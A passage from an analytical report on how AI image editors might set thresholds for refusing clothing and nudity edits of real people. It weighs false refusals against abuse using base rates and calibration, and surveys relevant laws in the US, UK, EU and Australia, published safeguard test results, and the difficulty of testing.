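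pH > (1 − p)B

which is the same as

p > B / (B + H)

| Harm of one missed abuse | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|
| 19B | 5% |
| 99B | 1% |
| 999B | 0.1% |

In the earlier example of a family's beach photograph, the estimated chance of abuse was 2 per cent. At that estimate, the break-even point is where a missed abuse is as bad as 49 false refusals. The system should therefore carry out the edit if a missed abuse is as bad as 19 false refusals, and refuse it if a missed abuse is as bad as 99.

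Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this threshold and points out that the costs need not be monetary. It can also be right to act on the less likely possibility, as in Elkan's example of a bank that declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a system with a 1 per cent threshold will refuse many people who have done nothing wrong. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to allocating donor kidneys.

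Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A developer would make this mistake by counting the harm of an abusive image twice, once as a loss from generating it and again as a gain from refusing. With H at 99B, that would halve the threshold to about 0.5 per cent.

The rule assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. If some refused users get the same image from another tool, H should be lower.

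### A base-rate example

Suppose an image editor receives 100,000 requests, 3 per cent of them abusive. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The 3 per cent comes from the public images Grok produced in early 2026, and another service's rate could be very different. The developer can choose between two checks.

| Check | Abuse stopped | Abuse missed | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
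| Catches 95% of abuse, with 2% false alarms | 2,850 | 150 | 1,940 |
| Catches 99% of abuse, with 10% false alarms | 2,970 | 30 | 9,700 |

The stricter check stops 120 more abusive requests and refuses 7,760 more legitimate ones. That is about 65 extra false refusals for each extra abusive request stopped, so the stricter check is justified only if H is more than about 65B. Its average is much lower, at 3.3 false refusals per abusive request stopped, because the average counts all the abuse it stops, most of which the looser check would also have stopped.

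The answer also depends on the base rate. If only one request in 1,000 were abusive, the stricter check would stop four more abusive requests and refuse about 8,000 more legitimate ones. H would then have to exceed about 2,000B.

The looser check's false alarm rate is realistic. The model that Fontana and colleagues used to search Grok conversations wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of those without confirmed abuse. The share of abuse it caught is less certain and could be as low as three-quarters. That model also had access to the finished image, which a check on the request alone would not have.

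Tests of text filters show a similar trade-off. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), letting a filter refuse 10 per cent of harmless prompts instead of 4 per cent cut the share of unsafe prompts answered from 4.6 to 2.4 per cent. If 3 per cent of prompts were unsafe, that would mean about 88 extra false refusals for each unsafe answer prevented. The harmless prompts came from a set of 250 designed to look dangerous, so false refusals would probably be less common in ordinary use.

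In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared language models as text moderators and found that the best choice depends on the base rate and on how much harm a miss does. One model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless items and missed 54 per cent of harmful ones, while another wrongly flagged 19 per cent and missed 9 per cent. At a 3 per cent base rate, the first model is the better choice if H is below about 6B, and the second is better if H is above that.

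A developer could use a stricter check for edits that expose more of somebody's body and a looser one for edits like changing the sky in a holiday photo.

### Turning a score into a probability

The rule works only if p is a real probability, which a classifier's score often isn't. All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. A simple correction, fitted on examples with known answers, cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

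A classifier's score also has to be adjusted for the service's base rate, the share of its requests that are abusive. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of abusive and legitimate requests, and it gives a new request a 90 per cent chance of being abusive. Elkan shows how to make the adjustment. If 3 per cent of the service's requests are abusive, the adjusted chance is about 22 per cent, and if one in 1,000 is abusive, it is about 0.9 per cent. With a 1 per cent threshold, the system should refuse the request on the first service and carry it out on the second.

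A second review could help with requests close to the threshold. At the threshold, the expected loss is just under B whether the system refuses or complies, so even a perfect review is worth no more than avoiding one false refusal. That may justify a slower automated check, but it usually won't justify a human reviewer unless a false refusal would seriously harm the user. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which applies the same threshold to computer security alerts, proposes escalating very uncertain cases even when they fall slightly below it.

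### What a false refusal costs, and who pays

Researchers have measured how often systems refuse harmless requests, but apparently not what the refused users lose. The price of an edit is a very rough estimate of that loss. Yang and colleagues paid between 1.1 and 3.9 cents per image for the commercial systems they tested. If a false refusal cost the user only 3.9 cents, the stricter check in the example would be worthwhile whenever an abusive image did more than about $2.50 of harm. Hardly anybody would put the harm of a realistic nude that low, but some users value an edit at far more than its price, which would raise the threshold.

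The harm of abuse and the burden of a refusal can also be roughly compared in time. The earlier illustration of lost health put the average loss per victim at about 9 days of full health, using assumed figures for how badly and how long victims suffer. If a refusal wastes five minutes of a user's time, 9 days is about 2,600 times as long. If only one victim in ten ever learns of the image, and the others lose nothing, the ratio falls to about 260. These numbers are too uncertain to set a policy, but they suggest that H could be hundreds of times B for a serious abuse and an ordinary refusal.

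False refusals don't fall evenly on users:

- Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of the prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures. For prompts about race, the figure was 44.0 per cent. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return an image for only 0.3 per cent of all prompts.
- *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested requests to transform photographs of faces. Requests involving the word "gay" met more refusals than those involving "straight", and requests involving Asian or Hispanic identities met more than those involving Black or White ones.
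- The Google and OpenAI systems that Yang and colleagues tested blocked about 20 per cent of requests to hide or soften something in a harmful picture. Some people who want to make a picture safer therefore can't.

None of these tests measured refusals of clothing edits, so the pattern there could differ. But a gay man whose harmless requests often fail loses more than the average user, and a single value of B doesn't reflect this difference.

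A model may also miss abuse more often for some groups than for others. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found some evidence that Meta's image generator was less likely to refuse requests for sexualised pictures of Black girls than of White or Asian girls. Developers should therefore compare rates of missed abuse and wrongful refusals across groups, because an overall error rate could look acceptable while one group gets less protection.

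Stricter systems tend to refuse more harmless requests. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested five older text-to-image systems in *OVERT* and found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and false refusals. For sexual content, though, four of the systems refused between 98.5 and 100 per cent of the harmful prompts, while their refusals of harmless ones ranged from 34 to 68 per cent. The harmless prompts were written to look risky, so these rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. The system that refused 68 per cent of them was hardly any safer than the one that refused 34 per cent, which suggests that a developer can sometimes reduce false refusals without letting much more abuse through.

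### Hard cases

The probabilities and harm ratios in these cases are assumptions. The assumed harm is 19B for a picture of an adult in ordinary swimwear and 99B for a realistic nude or a picture in underwear. The comparison with lost health suggests that 99B may be too low.

#### Swimwear edits of an adult

If H is 19 times B, the system should refuse a swimwear edit when the chance of abuse is above 5 per cent. Fontana and colleagues found that 5.2 per cent of the abusive conversations they confirmed, or about 79, involved replacing clothes with swimwear. The study does not report the number of harmless swimwear edits, so we cannot calculate what share of all swimwear edits are abusive.

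For the chance that a swimwear edit was abusive to be 5 per cent or less, Grok would have had to make about 1,500 harmless swimwear edits in the same sample, equal to 3 per cent of all its other images. That seems unlikely for a public assistant that people use for all sorts of pictures. An editor like Grok should therefore probably refuse to put a stranger in a bikini when nothing suggests that the person agreed. A swimwear shop's fitting tool gets many more harmless requests, so the same edit could be acceptable there.

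#### A user who says the photograph is their own

Suppose 10 per cent of swimwear requests are abusive, and that 60 per cent of honest users and 20 per cent of abusers say the photograph is of themselves. Among users who say this, the chance of abuse is 3.6 per cent, which is low enough to go ahead with swimwear but not with a nude.

This works only while abusers have no reason to lie. Once they learn that the statement helps them avoid a refusal, they may make it as often as honest users do, which would return the chance of abuse to 10 per cent. Few of the users who got sexual edits from Grok wrote as if they were the person in the picture, but that is weak evidence of what users would write if doing so changed the model's response. A live selfie that matches the photograph would be stronger evidence than a sentence because it is harder to fake, but it would require users to hand over more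 personal data.

#### Medical and clothes-fitting uses

Some legitimate users lose much more than five minutes when they are refused. A woman deciding on breast reconstruction after cancer may want to see how she could look afterwards. If refusing her is 20 times as bad as an ordinary false refusal, the threshold for refusing to generate a nude rises from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent.

A general-purpose editor can't rely on this, because anybody can claim a medical purpose. A hospital's own tool can, since its staff know who the patient is. B is higher and p is much lower there, so the edit is easy to justify. A refusal by the general-purpose editor also harms the patient less if the editor can direct her to a specialist service. Clothes-fitting tools have a similar advantage if they limit customers to the shop's products and block changes to pose or fabric.

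The nine instructions that Yang and colleagues tested included neither kind of edit, so their false refusal rates don't show how often such users are refused.

#### A public figure

Fame changes p but doesn't lower H, for the reasons given in the discussion of severity. People have many legitimate reasons to edit a picture of a prime minister, so a request to add a clown's nose is very unlikely to be abusive. A request for a realistic nude of the same prime minister is almost certainly abusive, because there is hardly any chance the prime minister agreed.

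A request for a cartoonish picture of a minister in swimwear on a beach during a crisis is less clear, because it could be ordinary satire. If the chance of a sexual result is 15 per cent, the system should not make the picture as requested, since the threshold is 5 per cent. It could instead offer to show the minister in a deckchair wearing a suit, which would keep the joke.

#### A series of small edits

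Suppose 1 per cent of the people who upload a portrait want to sexualise it, and they are three times as likely as everyone else to request a certain kind of small clothing change. After one such request, the chance that the user wants to sexualise the portrait is about 3 per cent. After two it is 8 per cent, and after three, 21 per cent. This assumes that each request is independent evidence of what the user wants, so the real increase may be slower.

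A check on each change alone gives 3 per cent every time, so with a threshold of 5 per cent it would allow all three. A check on the whole series would refuse at the second change. It should also set H by comparing the edited picture with the original photograph, because three mild changes can add up to a picture in underwear, for which the threshold is 1 per cent.

### When the person's age is uncertain

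If the person is known to be under 18, the system should refuse any sexualising edit, whatever the value of B and however likely it is that the user means well, because nobody can give valid consent to it. When the person's age is unclear, the relevant probability is the chance that they are under 18.

Suppose a user asks a system to edit a photograph of a woman to show her wearing lingerie from a shop. The user says that she is the woman and has good evidence for it. If she is an adult, the chance of abuse is 0.5 per cent, which is below the 1 per cent threshold for a picture in underwear, so the system would make the edit. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that she is 17. If she is 17, the edit is wrong whatever her purpose, so the total chance of a wrongful image is 5 per cent plus 0.5 per cent of the remaining 95, or about 5.5 per cent. This is well above the threshold, so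 the system should refuse.

That calculation treats harm to a minor as no worse than harm to an adult. If the harm to a minor is 999B instead of 99B, the expected harm of going ahead is about 50B, and the expected loss from refusing is about 0.9B. Nearly all of the expected harm then comes from the uncertainty about age.

Software can estimate age from a face, but even the best systems are wrong by about 2.5 years on average for people around 16 to 18, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. Errors are consistently larger for female faces. Services that need to know whether somebody is over 18 therefore often require an estimated age of at least 25, called a challenge age.

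Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). With a challenge age of 25, the best system wrongly passed 1.7 per cent of under-age faces, give or take 1 percentage point. If one photograph in ten shows a minor and half of the adults pass, about 0.4 per cent of the photographs that pass show a minor. That would be acceptable with a threshold of 1 per cent but not 0.1 per cent.

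The other half of the adults would fail. Many of them would be between 18 and 24, so young adults would get most of the false refusals. Errors also differ by ethnicity. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes a Guardian analysis of an Australian trial, in which young people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds were more likely to pass as over the age limit. The same check would therefore protect them less.

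Age estimates in an image editor will probably be less accurate than the NIST results. NIST's *innovatrics 003* (2026) lists the test pictures as visa photographs, mugshots, immigration application photographs and border webcam images. The webcam images often had poor lighting or awkward angles, but people upload much stranger pictures to an editor, including ones that software has already altered. An adult may also upload a photograph of herself at 16, and her identity document would show her current age rather than her age in the photograph. Other details, such as a school uniform or a caption about a classmate, can be better evidence of age than the face. If they point to a minor, a high age estimate from the face should not outweigh them.

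### If the estimate of harm is wrong

H is the weakest number in the method, because there is no tested scale for it and part of it is a moral judgement. Small studies can also badly underestimate it. If 99 victims in 100 suffer a harm of 10B and one suffers 10,000B because of blackmail or a suicide attempt, the average is about 110B, which gives a threshold of 0.9 per cent. A survey of 50 victims has a 60 per cent chance of including none of the worst-affected victims. Its estimate of H would then be 10B, which gives a threshold of 9 per cent.

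Even a correct average treats all cases of the same kind alike. If the conversation contains a threat, the system should use the much higher harm typical of blackmail instead of the average for all nudes. But many threats come only after the image is edited, so the average must also include some blackmail cases.

A more basic objection is that the people harmed are not the people who benefit. The rule lets enough small losses to users outweigh a serious harm to someone who never used the tool. Those users chose the tool and can try again or go elsewhere, while the woman in the photograph had no say. The developer's incentives make this worse, because refused users complain or cancel, while many victims never learn which tool made the image.

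One response is to give harm to victims extra weight. Weighting it ten times as heavily has the same effect on the threshold as multiplying H by ten, so varying H covers both this objection and errors in the estimate of H. The table repeats the calculation with H at 0.1, 1 and 10 times its assumed value.

| Request | Chance of abuse | Assumed H | H ÷ 10 | H | H × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different coat | 0.5% | B | Allow | Allow | Allow |
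| Swimwear, user says the photograph is their own | 3.6% | 19B | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Swimwear on somebody else, no sign of consent | 10% | 19B | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Third revealing change in a series | 21% | 99B | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Realistic nude, no sign of consent | 50% | 99B | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Lingerie, 5% chance that the person is under 18 | 0.5% if an adult | 99B for an adult, 999B for a minor | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

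Only the two swimwear decisions change. In general, a tenfold error in H doesn't change a decision if the odds of abuse are more than ten times the break-even odds, B/H, or less than a tenth of them. The choice between the two checks in the base-rate example is also fairly sensitive to H. The stricter check is better if H is 99B but not if it is 9.9B. If H is estimated at 999B, the stricter check is better even if the true H is a tenth of that.

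In the third row, if H for swimwear were only 1.9B, the rule would allow the edit despite a 10 per cent chance of abuse, but this applies only if the picture is not sexual. If it is sexual and the user makes clear that the person hasn't agreed, the consent requirement rules out the edit whatever H is.

For the swimwear edits, better evidence of consent may be more useful than a better estimate of H. Even if H were 190B, which would put the threshold at about 0.5 per cent, the system could allow the edit if a matching selfie cut the chance of abuse from 3.6 to 0.3 per cent. A developer can test how well such a check works in a few weeks, whereas a good clinical study of victims would take years.

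## What do laws and developers require now, and do the safeguards work?

In England and Wales, making a realistic nude of an adult without consent is now a crime even if nobody else sees it. The main US federal law punishes people who publish such an image or threaten to, but not people who only make one. The European Union's ban on AI systems that produce these images applies from 2 December 2026. In published tests, developers' safeguards stop most openly abusive requests, but the results show little about how well they stop clothing edits, which made up much of the abuse on Grok.

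| Rule | In force | Consent | Must somebody share the image? | How explicit | Intent or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: publishing a fake of an adult | 19 May 2025 | Must be absent | Yes | Nudity or sexual acts | Publisher intends harm or causes it |
| US: publishing a fake of a minor | 19 May 2025 | Irrelevant | Yes | Nudity or sexual acts | To abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade, or for sexual arousal |
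| US: platforms' removal duty | 19 May 2026 | Must be absent | Yes | Nudity or sexual acts | Irrelevant |
| England and Wales: making or requesting a fake of an adult | 6 February 2026 | Must be absent | No | Nudity, underwear or sexual acts | Deliberate act, whatever the motive |
| England and Wales: making or supplying a tool | 29 June 2026 | Matters to the defence | No | Nudity, underwear or sexual acts | What a reasonable person would think the tool is for |
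| EU: AI systems that make intimate images | 2 December 2026 | Must be absent | No | Exposed intimate parts or sexual acts | Intended purpose, or foreseeable result without adequate safeguards |
| EU: AI systems that make CSAM | 2 December 2026 | Irrelevant | No | Legal definition of CSAM | The same |
| UK: CSAM image generators | Not yet in August 2026 | Irrelevant | No | Indecent or prohibited images of a child | Made or adapted for the purpose |

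### United States

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish a "digital forgery" online. A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the person is an adult, publishing the image is an offence only if they did not consent to its publication, they had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, the image is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

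The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute that covers nudity and sexual acts, so publishing a fake image of a colleague in a bikini is not an offence under the Act. Making a fake nude of her and keeping it on a phone is not an offence under the Act either. The condition about voluntary exposure may also leave pornographic actors unprotected, such as the one in Kirkpatrick's example whose real scene somebody recreates frame by frame.

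The realism requirement is harder to apply. When Grok posts an edit in public, the reply shows that AI made it. A court would have to decide whether that context matters when a reasonable person views the image "as a whole". If it does, sharing a humiliating picture could be legal as long as the picture is clearly labelled. Most people in Kugler and Pace's survey, though, did not think a label made deepfake pornography less wrong.

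Congress set the same maximum sentence for publishing a fake as for publishing a real image. But threatening to publish a fake of an adult carries up to 18 months, compared with two years for a real image. For images of minors, the maximums are 30 months and three years. The evidence on harm gives little support for this difference, since a threat to publish a fake can be harder to end.

Other federal laws cover sexual imagery of minors. Steel writes that producing, viewing or distributing pornographic AI images of people under 18 is illegal even if no real child appears in them, but this is slightly too broad for images of invented children, because the statute Steel cites mainly concerns obscene material. For real children, the federal definition of child pornography includes pictures altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The TAKE IT DOWN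 Act leaves such material to those laws, so its own offence involving minors mainly adds nude images that do not meet that definition. According to Steel, teenagers who make sexual images of themselves have no formal exemption from child pornography laws, but prosecutors often choose education over charges.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to run a removal process (National Law Review, 2026). The victim or a representative sends a signed request that identifies the image and states that it is not consensual. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

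The deadline could make a large difference if platforms meet it. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual content to X. X removed nothing in three weeks, but it quickly removed content when the reports claimed copyright infringement. The duty to remove an image starts only when somebody finds it and complains, and it covers identical copies, so a slightly changed version may need a new request. The duty also doesn't require image-editor developers to refuse any requests.

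### England and Wales

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence to intentionally make a "purported intimate image" of an adult without their consent. The image must look like a photograph or film. The maker has a defence if they reasonably believed that the person consented, and a court considers what they did to find out. A "reasonable excuse" is also a defence, which ministers must review within two years. The maximum sentence is currently six months.

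This offence covers more kinds of image than the American one. The law on intimate images in England and Wales treats parts of the body as exposed when only underwear covers them or when they are visible through wet or transparent clothing. A realistic fake of a colleague in her underwear can therefore be illegal there but not under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It is less clear whether the offence covers fakes of people in ordinary swimwear. Brightening or cropping an existing nude image does not count as making a new one unless the change reveals something the original did not show.

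Requesting an image is a separate offence from creating one, and it applies even if nobody makes the image. The request must go to a person or be available to people. A public request to Grok on X probably qualifies because other users can read it, but a private instruction to a chatbot may not. If the chatbot refuses a private instruction, no image is created, so the user may have committed neither offence. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes the government's plan to make both offences "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act, which would place stricter duties on platforms.

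The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for creating these images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person, given all the circumstances, would think the supplier was providing it for that use. A site that advertises undressing people in photos plainly meets the test. An ordinary photo editor probably does not, but it could if its developer knew that many customers used it this way and did nothing.

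A developer has a defence if it proves it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. The Act does not define these steps or set an acceptable failure rate. Directors and managers can also be guilty if they agreed to the offence or knowingly allowed it. If penalties should reflect harm, it makes sense that the maximum penalty is higher for suppliers than for users, since one tool can produce images of thousands of people.

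For images of children, consent is irrelevant and less explicit material can be illegal. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM was already a crime. The older law covers "indecent" images that look like photographs, even if they show no nudity. Both that law and the new offence for adults depend on how old the person in the picture appears to be, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act depends on the person's actual age. A photograph of a 17-year-old edited to look 25 could therefore fall under the adult offence in England.

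A further offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers possession as well as supply of software made or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It had not come into force by August 2026. According to the factsheet, the government is targeting offenders who specially train models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". That is a statement of policy, though, and the offence has no defence of reasonable steps, so a developer would rely mainly on showing that it did not make or adapt its model for this use.

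The UK now also requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images as soon as reasonably practical, and within 48 hours of a report, according to the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*.

### The European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) comes closest of these laws to a rule on what a model should refuse. It amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to prohibit systems that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A second prohibition covers CSAM and has no exception for consent. Companies that break the AI Act's prohibitions face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

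A company may not offer a system intended for making such images. For any other system, the prohibition applies if two conditions are met:

1. The abusive result is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A general-purpose editor that can undress people in photographs meets the first condition, so its legality depends on its safeguards. The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on requests and images, and ways to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. The text sets no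 numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the European Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices, which date from February 2025, do not cover the new prohibitions.

The rule on explicitness leaves out much NSII. The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if they do not reveal intimate parts or depict sexual acts, so the prohibition does not cover most edits that put a woman in a bikini or underwear. Fewer than half of the abusive Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed involved removing clothing. The prohibition may also cover some of the other edits, such as those that made fabric transparent, but a company could comply with the regulation and still allow much of what happened on X.

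Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A company that offers a tool intended for making intimate images must have a way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box ticked by the user would probably not be enough, since the user is usually not the person depicted. Clothes-fitting and medical tools may show intimate parts if the person explicitly consents. Doctors may also use such images to treat a patient who cannot consent, for example in an emergency.

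The preamble also excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, which protects the crude political cartoon discussed earlier. Changing the background or brightness of an existing nude is allowed, but editing it to expose more is not. An image can count as realistic even if the body differs from the person's real one, so that difference is not a defence.

The ban on use is narrower than the ban on supply. It applies only when someone uses a system in order to make the prohibited material, so it doesn't cover accidental generation. The amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not impose obligations on people who use AI for purely personal activities. The ban on use therefore mainly affects organisations, and a man who makes a fake nude image of his neighbour at home could be prosecuted only under criminal law, if at all.

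The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, so publishing a system for free does not avoid the ban. But the corrective measures the rules expect depend partly on how a developer releases its system. A website operator can block a user or change a filter overnight, but a developer can't do either for a model people have already downloaded. The meaning of "significant technical modification" will matter a great deal here. Retraining a model on new pictures probably qualifies, but switching off a detachable filter may not.

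### Australia

The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act, a federal law passed in 2024, punishes people who send sexual deepfakes of adults without consent. The maximum is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made the material. The federal offence does not cover making an image and keeping it, though some states have their own laws.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has also acted against nudification services. MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) reports that three services left the country after eSafety required them to check users' ages. By June, seven of the most-used services were offline or complying. Age checks help keep children from seeing explicit content, but a service that checks every customer's age can still generate nude images of people without their consent.

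The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* lists proposed notices that would deal with the tools more directly by letting eSafety order online services to remove particular nudification apps and websites. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), which includes a part on take-down notices, was still an exposure draft in September.

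### Where developers draw the line

OpenAI and xAI have restricted edits of real people in different ways. OpenAI limited uploads of photorealistic people when it launched its Sora 2 video generator, and its newer image editor checks the request and the photograph together. In January 2026, X restricted edits of real people involving revealing clothing.

Restricting uploads avoids having to judge consent, but it also stops people from editing pictures of themselves. X's clothing rule similarly bars a woman from editing a photo of herself to see how she would look in a swimsuit. The rule is stricter as written than the EU regulation, which doesn't cover ordinary swimwear, but it left gaps in practice, as described earlier. Fontana and colleagues also cite Lefkowitz, who audited 43 incidents and argues that limiting image generation to paying users made money from the feature without dealing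 with the risk.

Developers of open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, can forbid abuse in the licence but cannot refuse requests made on someone else's computer. Fontana and colleagues report that Hawkins and others found many models for making non-consensual depictions of people on Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share models. Developers can best prevent this before release, for example by removing what the model has learned about sexual imagery.

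No developer seems to have published a full harm-based justification for its threshold for refusing edits. OpenAI's stricter moderation of content involving minors implies that it considers mistakes about them worse, but that ranking alone does not justify a particular threshold. A company would also have to state roughly how many harmless edits it would refuse to prevent one abusive image, and why, and explain whether it treats underwear more like nudity or ordinary clothing.

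The EU's lawmakers give a fuller explanation. In the preamble to their regulation, they cite dignity, autonomy and "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms", and defend the narrow scope as a justified limit on free expression and business. Their reasoning resembles the combination of consent and severity defended earlier. But they did not base the boundary between nudity and underwear on a measured difference in harm, and the rating experiments described earlier did not compare the two.

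### What the published figures measure

The available figures for missed abuse range from under 1 per cent to about 18 per cent, mostly because the tests counted different things.

| Source | What it examined | Abuse that got through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Images 2.0, standard mode | 3,112 prompts written to provoke forbidden images of all kinds | About 0.9% of prompts, after both checks | Not part of this test |
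| OpenAI, versions of Images 2.5 | Provocative sexual prompts | 0.52–1.04% of prompts | Not part of this test |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 models from Google and OpenAI | Photographs paired with fixed instructions | 12.9% (Google) and 18.4% (OpenAI) of instructions with a harmful purpose | 14.0% and 11.5% |
| Fontana and colleagues, Grok, February–March 2026 | Public conversations in which Grok produced an image | No rate available; 2.94–3.05% of the conversations contained NSII | Unknown |

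The first figure is calculated from OpenAI's results, which imply that about 27 forbidden images got past both checks.

The results for Images 2.0 and for the models that Yang and colleagues tested aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that OpenAI's checks became 20 times better. OpenAI counted forbidden images that got past its checks, while Yang and colleagues counted requests that the system did not block. A system that accepts a harmful instruction may still return a harmless picture. Yang and colleagues also included many kinds of harm besides sexual content, and OpenAI chose its own prompts. Images 2.0 may well be better, but showing this would require giving the older and newer systems the same requests.

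The study left out refused requests, so the Grok figure isn't a failure rate. The 1,526 abusive conversations it confirmed could be all the abusive requests users made, or a tenth of about 15,000.

A rate per prompt can also make a system look safer than it is against a persistent user. If 1 per cent of abusive prompts succeed and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has nearly a 10 per cent chance of getting an image. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance could be higher or lower. Developers should also report how many abusive users eventually succeed and how soon the system stops them.

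The most important missing figures are how often an image editor will alter a stranger's photo to show them in lingerie, and how often it refuses to show a customer in a dress they want to try on. An overall rate for sexual prompts doesn't show either. Both need to be measured on the same version of the same system, because a developer can lower the first by refusing nearly every clothing edit.

### Why testing is hard

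A developer who tests whether a model will make CSAM may commit a crime if the model does so. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, writes that existing UK law blocked companies from testing models for CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to significant legal risk. Hanson argues that developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

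Developers can avoid much of this problem for adults by paying them to provide photographs and getting their explicit consent to every kind of edit in the test, including nudity. Private tests with these participants should fall outside both the English offence, which requires a lack of consent, and the American one, which requires publication. The law is therefore a poor excuse for not publishing error rates for clothing edits of adults. The legal risk is much greater for a company that uses photographs of celebrities or strangers.

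Consent cannot solve the problem for minors. Using a 19-year-old volunteer who looks younger is also legally risky, because English law can treat a realistic image as showing a child if the person in it looks like one.

In the UK, the Crime and Policing Act lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The original proposal concerned only tools for making CSAM, but a UK Parliament memorandum describes a broader power, and Hanson's letter extends it to grooming advice, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the testers could include technology companies and child safety charities, which could examine models before release. A developer that tests responsibly still needs authorisation to be protected, and the defence exists only once ministers have made the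 regulations.

The EU regulation exempts conduct covered by a "without right" defence in national law, and its preamble gives testing a system's compliance as an example. But if a member state's criminal law has no such defence, the preamble probably can't create one, so the same test could be lawful in one country and risky in another. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has exceptions for police work and for legitimate medical, scientific or educational disclosures, but these concern publication and don't permit a developer to produce CSAM.

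Without authorisation, a developer can still test parts of the system separately:

- It can switch off image generation and check whether the system refuses written requests.
- With parents' permission, it can use ordinary photographs of children to measure how often the system recognises that somebody is under 18.
- It can ask an organisation that lawfully holds abuse images to run the final image check and report only the error rates.

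These results are hard to combine because the checks may not fail independently. If the system failed to recognise 2 per cent of minors, its other checks missed 1 per cent of sexual edits, and these failures were independent, about one abusive request in 5,000 would get through. But a photograph that makes a teenager look older could also confuse the other checks, so the real rate could be much higher. In OpenAI's own test, the two checks tended to miss some of the same images.

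Authorised testers would also need many attempts to show that failures are rare. If 3,000 attempts produce no abusive image, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and every failure would create the kind of image that the test is meant to prevent. Testers could reduce that harm by using invented children and deleting any abusive images immediately, but tests with invented children would not show how well the system protects a real child whose photograph somebody uploads.

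## Does refusal prevent harm or move it elsewhere?

Refusal probably does some of both, and nobody seems to have measured the proportions. Somebody determined to make NSII can find another tool, so if a mainstream editor refuses, they may just get the same image elsewhere (displacement). But many people who make these images say they do it out of curiosity or as a joke, and some of them might not bother to look for another tool.

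### The alternatives

The easiest alternative to a model that refuses is a commercial nudification service. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) identified 54 such services from posts in six online groups about AI-made sexual content. Two-thirds of the posts that mentioned a service included a referral link, which typically earns the poster free credits. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 nudification websites that put the size of the business at more than $36 million.

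The other main alternative is an unfiltered open-weight model. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a message board where people ask strangers to make sexual images, and identified 24,105 fake images and videos. According to a commercial detection tool, a single open-weight model had produced 66.5 per cent of the videos. About 56 per cent of the items showed people who were not celebrities, although the software that sorted them was only 88 per cent accurate in a test. Private individuals became easier targets once the tools needed only one picture.

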